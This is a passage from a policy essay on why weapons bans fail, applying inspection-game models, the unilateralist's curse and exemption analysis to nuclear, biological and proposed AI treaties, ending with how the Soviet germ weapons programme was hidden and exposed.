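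The table applies the formula to an ordinary firm and to an enforcer that runs its own inspectors. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the model behaves.

| | Ordinary firm | Enforcer that inspects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if undetected (G) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if caught (L) | 30 | 5 |
| Probability of detection (p) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Detection needed to deter, G/(G + L) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
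| Average result of cheating | −10 | +9.25 |

Suppose a firm and the enforcer of a ban would each gain 10 by cheating undetected. The firm has a 50 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose 30, so cheating has an expected value of −10 and the firm complies. The enforcer has only a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose 5, so its expected value is 9.25. The enforcer need not be greedier or less ethical than the firm to have this incentive. Its loss is small because powerful states escape most punishments, and its chance of detection is small because the inspectors work for the organisation they would have to expose. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, warns that national regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold their own country's law.

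Stiffer penalties alone would do little to deter the enforcer. If it faced the firm's loss of 30, it would still expect to gain 8 by cheating. With detection at 5 per cent, L would have to exceed 190, nineteen times the gain, before the enforcer had a reason to stop. Better detection alone is not enough here either, since at p = 0.5 and L = 5 the enforcer still expects to gain 2.5. Putting the enforcer in the firm's position requires both stiffer penalties and better detection.

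An enforcer's rivals can detect cheating when its own staff will not. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the equivalent in Utah. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* claims that inspectors working alongside the staff of AI laboratories and data centres could similarly make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That may be right for the buildings the inspectors are in, but it doesn't tell us much about the chance of detecting a run in a data centre that nobody has declared.

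The loss might also exceed the formal penalties. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if other states see American AI development as a severe enough threat, the risk that they take extreme preventive action against the United States may rise. It therefore suggests that the United States should aim to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. A missile strike would do more harm than a fine, but rivals would have to find the programme first. With p at 0.05, even a loss of 100 would leave the enforcer 4.5 ahead on average.

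The gain from cheating also grows as other parties comply. Suppose the ban works so well that the technology is now worth 100 to anyone who has it secretly. With the same inspectors and the same penalty, the firm that used to lose 10 by cheating now gains 35. Deterring it now requires a detection probability above 77 per cent, where 25 per cent used to be enough. An inspectorate that was adequate in the first year of the ban may be far too weak by the tenth.

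The timing of detection also matters. In another of Avenhaus's models, the cheat's profit grows until inspectors discover the violation. A thorough inspection at the end of the year will find everything, and the cheaper inspections in between only help find violations sooner. This may be good enough for a chemical plant. But if a forbidden weapon would let its owner defy everyone else, discovering it after completion may bring no penalty, so p has to be the chance of finding the programme before the weapon is complete.

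### Inspectors and cheats who anticipate each other

So far we have treated p as fixed, but inspectors choose where to look and cheats plan around them. Mathematicians call this an inspection game. Some of the first serious work on such games dates from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) describe the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally leads the inspected party to behave legally, assuming that any violator acts strategically.

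Avenhaus's simplest example is ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay, and the checks would waste money. If inspectors then stopped checking, nobody would pay, and checks would become worthwhile again. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, inspectors check a fraction of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. The fraction of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of one check divided by the fine.

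Suppose the fare is 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.5. Inspectors then check 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of passengers cheat. A higher fine reduces cheating but never ends it, because inspectors who expected no cheating would stop checking.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the fare inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, whereas the model predicts that they should break even. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. A government with its own people in an inspectorate has the same advantage on a much larger scale. It doesn't need luck, because it can learn the schedule and move equipment the night before.

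An arms inspector wants compliance rather than fines, which changes the result. If inspections never produce false alarms, a high enough chance of detection is sufficient to deter cheating, as in the formula above. If inspections sometimes accuse an innocent state, and a false accusation harms the inspector too, Avenhaus finds that some cheating persists, as in Munich. An inspector who trusts the state would rather skip the inspection than risk a false accusation, and the state can take advantage of this. Cheating increases as false alarms become more frequent and more embarrassing.

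He also finds that the inspector can prevent cheating by credibly announcing in advance that inspections will always take place and how sensitive they will be. The state then knows that inspections will not become laxer, and it complies, provided the inspector accepts a high enough rate of false alarms.

Inspections are hard to make credible when the party being inspected is also in charge, because an inspector who needs that party's permission cannot promise to inspect in every case. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has this weakness whenever the United States or China is the suspect.

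### If the technology would destroy its owner

The main reply to these arguments is that a secret monopoly may not benefit the government that holds it. If superintelligence would escape its makers' control and kill everyone, a government that built it in a hidden laboratory would be destroyed too.

To add this to the model, let q be the probability that the technology causes a disaster, and D the harm that disaster would do to the cheater. The gain from undetected cheating then falls from G to G − qD. If G is 10, D is 100 and q is 0.1, that gain is zero, and the enforcer in the table would lose slightly by cheating, even with its compliant inspectors and small penalty. If q is 0.05, the enforcer would still gain 4.5 by cheating.

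*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, calculates a similar threshold for the chance of disaster that would remove the advantage of building alone. The threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

The title refers to the usual picture of an arms race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. A ban between such parties needs constant policing. In an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt, each side prefers to comply unless it expects the other to cheat.

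Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. They accept for the sake of argument what advocates of racing believe, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. It then follows, they say, that a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control, or destroy democracy in the country that wins. They illustrate the game with these payoffs to one side:

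| | If the other side complies | If the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0 |
| Cheat | 2 | 1 |

(Their table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text makes clear which they mean.) If the 2 were anything above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

With these payoffs, a side that thinks the other will comply with probability r expects 10r from compliance and 1 + r from cheating. Compliance is better once r is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for cheating alone. If that payoff were 9, still less than the 10 from mutual compliance, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would comply.

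*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American policy institute RAND, reaches a more conditional answer. In its model, two countries choose whether to develop human-level AI cautiously or quickly. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B, but if either has hurried, both lose c to a catastrophe. A country that stays cautious while its rival hurries has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one half. Hurrying while the rival is cautious therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, mutual caution can hold. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, so mutual caution can hold if c is more than 24.

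Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds. Repetition often helps cooperation because a country that cheats may face retaliation later. But this game ends when one side succeeds, so the threat of retaliation works best while success in each round is unlikely. A country that thinks it is months from finishing has much less reason to fear retaliation next year.

Even in an assurance game, fear can be enough to start the race. Katzke and Futerman describe a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build. To prevent this, verification would have to bring its estimate of the chance that China will build below 10 per cent. But states often resist inspections because inspectors also learn military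 secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman hope that superintelligence projects will be distinct enough from ordinary AI for inspectors to check them without learning much else.

### What leaders have to believe

The assurance argument works only on leaders who think the danger applies to their own projects. A government may believe that the technology is deadly in the hands of rivals and careless companies but manageable in a well-guarded laboratory with the best scientists. It would then sincerely want a ban while thinking it could safely break the ban itself. Stories in which governments slow AI down usually assume, as *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes it, that the US government "wakes up" to a risk to humanity's existence, but it could do so and still think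 its own project safe.

The enforcer might even have a point in thinking its secret programme is safe, which makes cheating more tempting. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to raise the risk of losing control because the competitors hurry. If everyone else has stopped, a secret programme can take its time, which lowers that risk, q. So a well-kept ban may both increase the prize for cheating and reduce the danger. But a secret project also has fewer outsiders to point out its mistakes, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

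The evidence on what powerful people believe is mixed. The philosophy teacher notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the risk "not zero", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks it is probably not negligible, and China's president Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. The teacher concludes from the company heads' estimates that an agreement with China should be possible. Yet all four company heads are competing to build the technology. They may expect others to build it if they stop, as the assurance game predicts. In that case a reliable treaty would help, unless they also believe their own project is the safe one.

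The people who decide also have personal interests, which may differ a lot from their country's. One reader of the teacher's essay pointed out that fast progress could let an individual live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The teacher replied that most government decision-makers don't think about this, though company heads might.

Power is a more ordinary motive. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, making a coup far more likely to succeed. They count this as a cost of racing to build one, which it is for the country, but a leader who wants to stay in office for life would count it as part of G.

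### The unilateralist's curse

A ban can also fail when every leader believes in the danger and none seeks personal gain. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as releasing sulphate particles to cool the planet. All of them care only about the common good, but each has to estimate whether the action would do good or harm, and may get it wrong. If the action is harmful, the group suffers if even one member mistakenly judges it beneficial and goes ahead. The chance of this rises with the number of members.

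If each of N actors independently has a probability m of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − m)^N. If m is 10 per cent, that chance is 19 per cent with two actors, about 65 per cent with ten, and 88 per cent with twenty.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is one possible example. He realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set the British project in motion. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

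The formula assumes that governments' errors are independent, but they are probably not, because leaders read much the same science and sometimes the same intelligence. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of anyone going ahead would be only 10 per cent. The true figure presumably lies between that and the formula's result, but a shared mistake would lead all ten to build at once.

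Reducing the number of countries that can build the technology lowers the risk, but it also brings back the monopoly problem, because the fewer there are, the more each could gain by cheating.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests. Someone who alone thinks the action safe should treat the others' refusal as evidence that he is wrong. In one of their examples, a person deciding alone may act on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but each of four people should wait for an estimate above 1, on a scale where a typical error is also 1. They also recommend sharing information and discussing the question. A government with a covert programme cannot do this with outsiders without admitting that the programme exists, so its scientists and generals can only compare opinions with each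 other.

The unilateralist's curse also affects punishment. Bostrom and colleagues note that the same reasoning applies where any one member can block a joint action, as with the Security Council's vetoes. If each of the five permanent members independently had a 10 per cent chance of opposing a justified sanction, at least one would oppose it about 41 per cent of the time, even if none of them acted out of self-interest.

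*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this remedy, pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity. People who defied a consensus have often been right, and a ban would rely on some of them to expose secret programmes. If a secret programme employs a hundred people and each has a 1 per cent chance of telling outsiders, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Governments understand this, so they pick people they trust and tell each of them as little as possible.

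## Exemptions that let the powerful continue legally

A government that swears its scientists to secrecy is usually hiding work that its rules forbid. If it has enough influence over the wording of a ban, it can get that work exempted instead of hiding it. An exemption lets a named actor, or anyone working for a named purpose such as defence, continue work forbidden to others. An exempt party risks no penalty, so it has nothing to weigh against the gain from continuing.

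### Keeping the technology inside the military

Besides a complete ban on nanotechnology, Reynolds considered confining the research to classified military programmes. A government could pay for so much secret research that most specialists worked for it. It could pass a law like the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes private research cumbersome and treats some information as "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone discovers it. It could also hold back civilian companies with export controls, contracts and informal pressure, as the US government had done with encryption.

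Military planners would find a nanotechnology ban that exempted military work attractive. Steamships, repeating firearms and high explosives gave the Western powers almost unchallenged supremacy in the nineteenth century, and Reynolds thought nanotechnology might do the same in the twenty-first. He imagined artificial diseases that would hide in the bodies of enemy leaders until triggered. He added that the policy might also please people who disliked civilian uses, such as greatly extending life or drastically altering the body. Citizens who wanted the technology stopped and officials who wanted it for themselves could therefore support the same law.

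Reynolds retells two stories about the atomic programme, taken from the lawyer Harold Green, that illustrate how such a law treats outsiders. A small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention, and learned that it contained a highly classified idea for making bomb material. The executives could not legally keep using their own invention unless the government investigated and cleared everyone involved. In 1953 a prominent scientist who had left the programme five years earlier asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a secure safe, because he had done weapons calculations in his own laboratory. The commission considered him impossible to clear, so he had broken the law by producing the calculations and had no legal way to keep them.

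Reynolds objected to repeating this because he thought classification would damage the civilian economy and drive some of the research underground. He quoted Admiral David Jeremiah, who feared that officials would restrict commercial work while people outside their reach gained "an irrevocable advantage". Reynolds admitted that this danger was smaller than under a complete ban, because the country would at least have the technology. He also expected secret military nanotechnology to be more dangerous and less reliable than the civilian kind, since fewer people would test it and look for faults. He added that if the technology cured cancer or reversed ageing, the Pentagon would control the treatment and could offer it to its political supporters.

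That last worry is speculative. Reynolds conceded that it sounded like the plot of a thriller, but he thought even false rumours of such favours could harm a democracy. The safety objection is stronger. Joy wanted to stop research because of accidents as well as attacks, and moving the research into closed laboratories does not prevent accidents there.

When a country forbids nanotechnology to its citizens but secretly spends heavily on it, other governments will notice and are unlikely to conclude that the country wants the technology stopped.

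### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gives five countries the best-known exemption in arms control. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified, China by little more than two years. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

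The two groups make different promises:

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Not to transfer them to anyone, or help other states to get them (Article I) | "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them (Article II) |
| Inspection | None required | IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities (Article III) |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to it (Article IV) | The same right |
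| Disarmament | "to pursue negotiations in good faith" (Article VI) | The same duty |

No article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states a right to their weapons. They keep them because the prohibition in Article II applies only to the other members. Article VI is supposed to be what those members get in return, but it is vague. It requires negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general disarmament, but it sets no deadline and no number of warheads. It also doesn't say who should judge whether a government is negotiating in good faith. Inspectors can weigh a non-nuclear state's plutonium and compare it with the records, but Article VI sets nothing they could measure.

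The five nuclear-weapon states can also block any change to these terms, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including all five.

The other members had their best chance to demand more in 1995. The drafters had provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority could extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let the majority ask, at each renewal, what the five had done about disarmament. The conference extended the treaty indefinitely. That decision is easier to understand given that the other members could not let the exemption expire without letting the whole treaty expire, which would have freed their neighbours to build bombs too.

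In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. This went further than the disarmament promise in Article VI, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. But the opinion was advisory, so no court or council can enforce it. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) describes how it helped lead to a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty mostly binds countries that had already given up nuclear weapons.

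### Whether the five have kept their side

The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that it had 12,187 in January 2026, including those of the four nuclear-armed countries outside the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. The total fell by more than four fifths, mostly through American and Russian cuts, which is evidence against the view that Article VI of the treaty has had no effect.

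About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and all nine nuclear-armed countries were modernising their forces. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every few years to review it and adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes three consecutive failures to adopt one. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In May 2026, according to diplomats who spoke anonymously, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran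 could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international safeguards.

In each of these disputes, one of the five was protecting its own conduct or pressing a demand on someone else. The five did not cause every difficulty, since Iran also refused to compromise. But Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a successor to New START, so even if adopted, the text would have required little of the two countries with the largest arsenals.

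### The complaint of unequal treatment, and the defence

India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He asked why India's weapons would be dangerous if the five countries' weapons increased security. He inferred that Western governments believed nuclear deterrence worked because they kept their bombs, and he saw no reason why it should stop working in Asia. He also thought that extending the treaty indefinitely had made the exemption permanent and so legitimised it. He wrote that India would accept disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots.

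Singh also complained that nuclear powers faced no penalty for helping others to get the bomb. He accused China of supplying nuclear technology to Pakistan, and the United States of tolerating it. If he was right, China had broken Article I, the treaty's main restriction on nuclear powers, and had kept its exemption anyway.

Singh's reasoning supports more bombs at least as well as it supports fewer. If India needs one because China has one, Pakistan can say the same about India, and it carried out its own tests about two weeks after India's. Singh was also defending tests his government had just carried out. Still, the inequality can weaken a ban even if one rejects his conclusion. George Perkovich argued in the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* that people need not accept the charge of racism to recognise its political power, especially in former colonies. He expected India and Pakistan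 not to give up their programmes without equity, and many other countries to stop supporting an unequal regime. The first prediction has held so far, but the second looks too pessimistic, because almost every state still belonged to the treaty in 2026.

The political scientist Joseph Nye, a former American assistant secretary of defence, argued the other side in the Taipei Times (2005). He wrote that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb, but nobody can undo its invention. If every country agreed to disarm, some might cheat, and secretive dictatorships would be the most likely to succeed. Each additional nuclear state also increases the chance of an accident, a badly handled crisis or a theft by terrorists. Those risks fall on other countries, so a government cannot claim that getting the bomb is purely its own choice.

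Nye thought that countries could accept unequal possession as moral if the holders kept the weapons only for self-defence, took special steps to make their use less likely, used them to help preserve the independence of all states, and reduced their arsenals as political conditions permitted. In 2005 he judged that the treaty came close to this. He also pointed out that most members obey it out of self-interest, because inspections reassure them about their neighbours. President Kennedy expected 25 countries to have the bomb within a decade, but more than sixty years later only nine have it.

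Henry Sokolski, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation*, doubts that states without nuclear weapons needed a concession at all. Having fewer nuclear states reduces the risk of an accidental nuclear war, or of one that a third party provokes between great powers. That benefits states with and without the bomb, so he considers even discriminatory safeguards worth having.

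These are good arguments for having nine nuclear states rather than 25, but much weaker ones for letting those states decide how long their exemption lasts. Nye held that Article VI cannot require prompt disarmament unless that would make the world more stable, and a government that wants to keep its weapons will seldom conclude that it would. His conditions, which include preserving the independence of all states, also look harder to meet than they did in 2005. Russia has since invaded Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

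### Defensive work on germs

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets the same rule for every member. None may develop, produce or keep germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. Any member may therefore use the exemption for protective or peaceful work, but in practice a country with large military laboratories can use it far more than one without.

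Joy had cited the convention as a hopeful precedent. Charles Piller replied in the Los Angeles Times article *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* that it was "a thin reed", partly because of this loophole for defensive research. He wrote that nearly all the research and development is the same for attack and defence, more so than for any other kind of weapon.

Researchers defending against germ weapons take many of the same steps as a weapons designer. To test a vaccine, they have to grow the germ and infect animals with it. To find out whether the vaccine would stop an altered strain, they have to alter the strain. To check whether a detector would notice an attack, they may want to spray something that behaves like the real weapon. Each step has a legitimate defensive purpose. The difference appears late, when a programme makes far more of the germ than any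 experiment needs or fits it to a bomb or a missile.

Even work with no military purpose can produce dangerous knowledge. Hughes mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a viral contraceptive for mice and created a mousepox virus that killed all the mice it infected.

Hughes nevertheless makes a strong case for exempting defensive research. He points out that nobody can develop smallpox vaccines without working on smallpox. Developing antibiotics and devices for detecting germs likewise requires work on the germs themselves. Countries need these defences against natural outbreaks, such as SARS and avian flu, as well as against attacks. They also need them because some states cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Hughes expects the same difficulty with nanotechnology and robotics,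 where a ban on defensive research would leave those who obeyed it exposed to those who did not.

The need for vaccines is a better argument for an exemption than any the five nuclear powers can offer. A vaccine protects people without threatening anyone and can be shared with the whole world, while a nuclear bomb protects its owner mainly by threatening others, and sharing it would defeat the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

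But the argument supports defensive research, which doesn't have to be secret. The convention has no inspectorate, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would let international agencies investigate laboratories that could do biodefence work. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have allowed, among other measures, spot inspections of biodefence facilities. According to Hughes, the Bush administration wanted to protect companies' biotechnology secrets and the secrecy of American biodefence research, which it said it needed to continue. Developing countries also complicated the negotiations by insisting that any new system should help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes.

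The American concern had some basis, because an inspector who learns which germs a country has prepared for also learns which ones it has not. But without inspectors, each government certifies its own work. Inspectors could have compared the amounts, strains and equipment in a laboratory with its declared purpose, even though they could not have seen anyone's intentions.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service finds a closed military laboratory growing anthrax. This would prove a violation of a complete ban, but it proves very little if the ban exempts defensive work, because the laboratory may be testing a vaccine. Governments are deterred only by the chance that others can establish they cheated, which can stay low even when the laboratory is certain to be found. The foreign service may then advise its own government to expand its "defensive" work as well.

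### Telling a justified exemption from a loophole

Some exemptions are worth having. To tell them from loopholes, it helps to ask whether someone other than the beneficiary granted the exemption, whether an outsider inspects the work, whether other parties know what it covers, and whether it ends unless those parties agree to renew it.

| | Classified military research | The five nuclear-weapon states | Defensive work on germs |
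|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The government, to itself | The treaty's members, but each of the five can block a change | The convention, though each state decides which of its projects qualify |
| Who inspects it | Officials with security clearance | Nobody, under the treaty | No international inspectorate |
| Is it published? | The law is, the research is not | Yes, as a definition with a cut-off date | The rule is, but the convention does not require states to publish their projects |
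| Does it expire? | Only if the government chooses | No, since the vote of 1995 | No |

Classified research does worst on this test, as one would expect of an exemption that a government writes for itself. The nuclear exemption is at least public. Other members know which countries have it and roughly how many warheads they hold, so they can complain about specific failures.

The rules for the remaining stocks of smallpox virus come closest to providing good answers to all four questions. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed their samples or gave them up until only two sites officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in what is now Russia. A WHO committee reviews the experiments these sites propose, WHO teams inspect the sites for safety, and member states hear what the research has found. Member states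 also set dates for destroying the last samples, then repeatedly postponed them. A deadline therefore doesn't guarantee destruction, but each postponement at least required the holders to explain why they still needed the virus. The system covers only declared samples, so a government with a hidden stock would escape these checks.

Inspection is probably the hardest of the four to get, because a government can nearly always say that outsiders would learn its weaknesses. Inspectors may be able to partly meet that objection by checking quantities, or looking for equipment for spraying germs, without learning which vaccines a country lacks. If a government refuses even this, its claim to need an exemption for defence deserves much less trust.

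An expiry date helps only if the exemption can end while the ban continues. In 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not end the exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states and keep the ban on everyone else. A better rule would have required the five to ask the other members for a renewal at fixed intervals, while the ban on everyone else continued regardless. But the five would have had little reason to sign such a treaty in 1968, and a weaker treaty that included them may well have been better than a stronger one without them.

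The same problem could arise with AI. The White House accord of September 2026 consists of company promises, which would not bind a military laboratory. The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind states, but it exempts AI models that already exist at signing. This exemption works much like the 1967 cut-off, because the limits on training would stop anyone else from catching up. If the United States and China won't sign without that exemption, the agreement could still list the exempt models, open their military uses to some form of inspection, and require both governments to ask the other members at fixed intervals for consent to keep using them.

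## How governments hid forbidden programmes and how they were found out

The Biological Weapons Convention let its members study germs for defence, so the Soviet Union could have done a great deal of research legally. But it wanted weapons and ran a secret programme to get them while it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the programme as by far the largest of its kind.

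### A treaty sponsor that cheated from the start

When President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up its offensive germ weapons, Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then settled the final wording with the Americans. Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two governments deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections.

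At the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme, which dated from 1928. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of such weapons, so developing them was still legal. The Soviet Union was in violation of the convention from the day it took effect in March 1975.

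The expanded programme relied on the new methods of molecular genetics. Its scientists wanted germs that antibiotics could not kill, and germs with surfaces altered to evade vaccines and detectors. Leitenberg attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff and the commission that ran military industry. The scientists supported it partly because military money helped the Academy's biologists rebuild Soviet genetics, which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had ruined under Stalin.

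Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, founded in 1973. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company with some forty research and production sites, whose staff were split about evenly between developing new weapons and developing cures. The cover worked because a visitor would meet people who really did make vaccines.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, including those of the defence, agriculture and health ministries, plus a testing range on an island in the Aral Sea. A reviewer of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* writes that as many as 65,000 people worked on germ weapons between 1928 and 1992. An idle factory is much easier to explain to an inspector than a stockpile of weapons. The Soviet military held some stockpiles, but it also kept at least seven or eight factories in reserve, which together could begin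 producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a large city in the Urals. At least 66 people died over the next few weeks, and animals died in villages up to fifty kilometres away. Soviet officials said that people had eaten meat from infected cattle. The United States publicly questioned this in 1980 but could not prove anything.

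The meat story was false but believable, because livestock in the Urals do get anthrax and people can catch it from meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons, talked to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found their account plausible.

The bodies contained better evidence, because eaten anthrax usually attacks the gut, while inhaled anthrax attacks the chest. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and autopsy notes hidden from the KGB. In 1993 they and American colleagues published the results for 42 victims, which pointed to inhaled spores. Meselson had taken a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, in line with that day's wind.

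By then Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had admitted that the military was responsible. He had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979. The false explanation had lasted thirteen years, even though the accident killed dozens of people in a big city and foreign governments knew about it within months.

### Two defectors and an incomplete confession

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British and American officials what his institute did. In March 1990 the two governments asked Moscow to end the programme. By Leitenberg's count, their leaders and senior officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

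Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Officials had been discussing it in writing since November 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and had proposed destroying the stockpiles while keeping everything else. But Soviet officers habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, so he may not have known its full extent. He was also losing control of the country by then, and probably wanted to avoid a fight with the military.

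British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The organisation's first deputy director, Kanatzhan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), helped manage the visit. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. He knew how its institutes and factories fitted together, while Pasechnik had known one institute well.

In 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin, the leader of newly independent Russia, publicly admitted that the programme had existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it but, according to Leitenberg, did neither. More defectors came out, and in September 1992 the United States and Britain said that the work was still going on. They got Russia to sign a Trilateral Statement promising access to the defence ministry's germ laboratories. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks on how to arrange this from 1993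 until they ended in 1996.

Western funding achieved more than the Trilateral Statement. The United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and their experts could inspect them. But the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and he could not say whether or when the offensive programme had ended. He was also troubled that Vladimir Putin had listed "genetic" weapons among Russia's future needs in 2012.

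### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Some Soviet officials thought the United States was cheating too, and American agencies had encouraged them to think so. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and germ weapons. After Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to claim that an offensive germ programme continued in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

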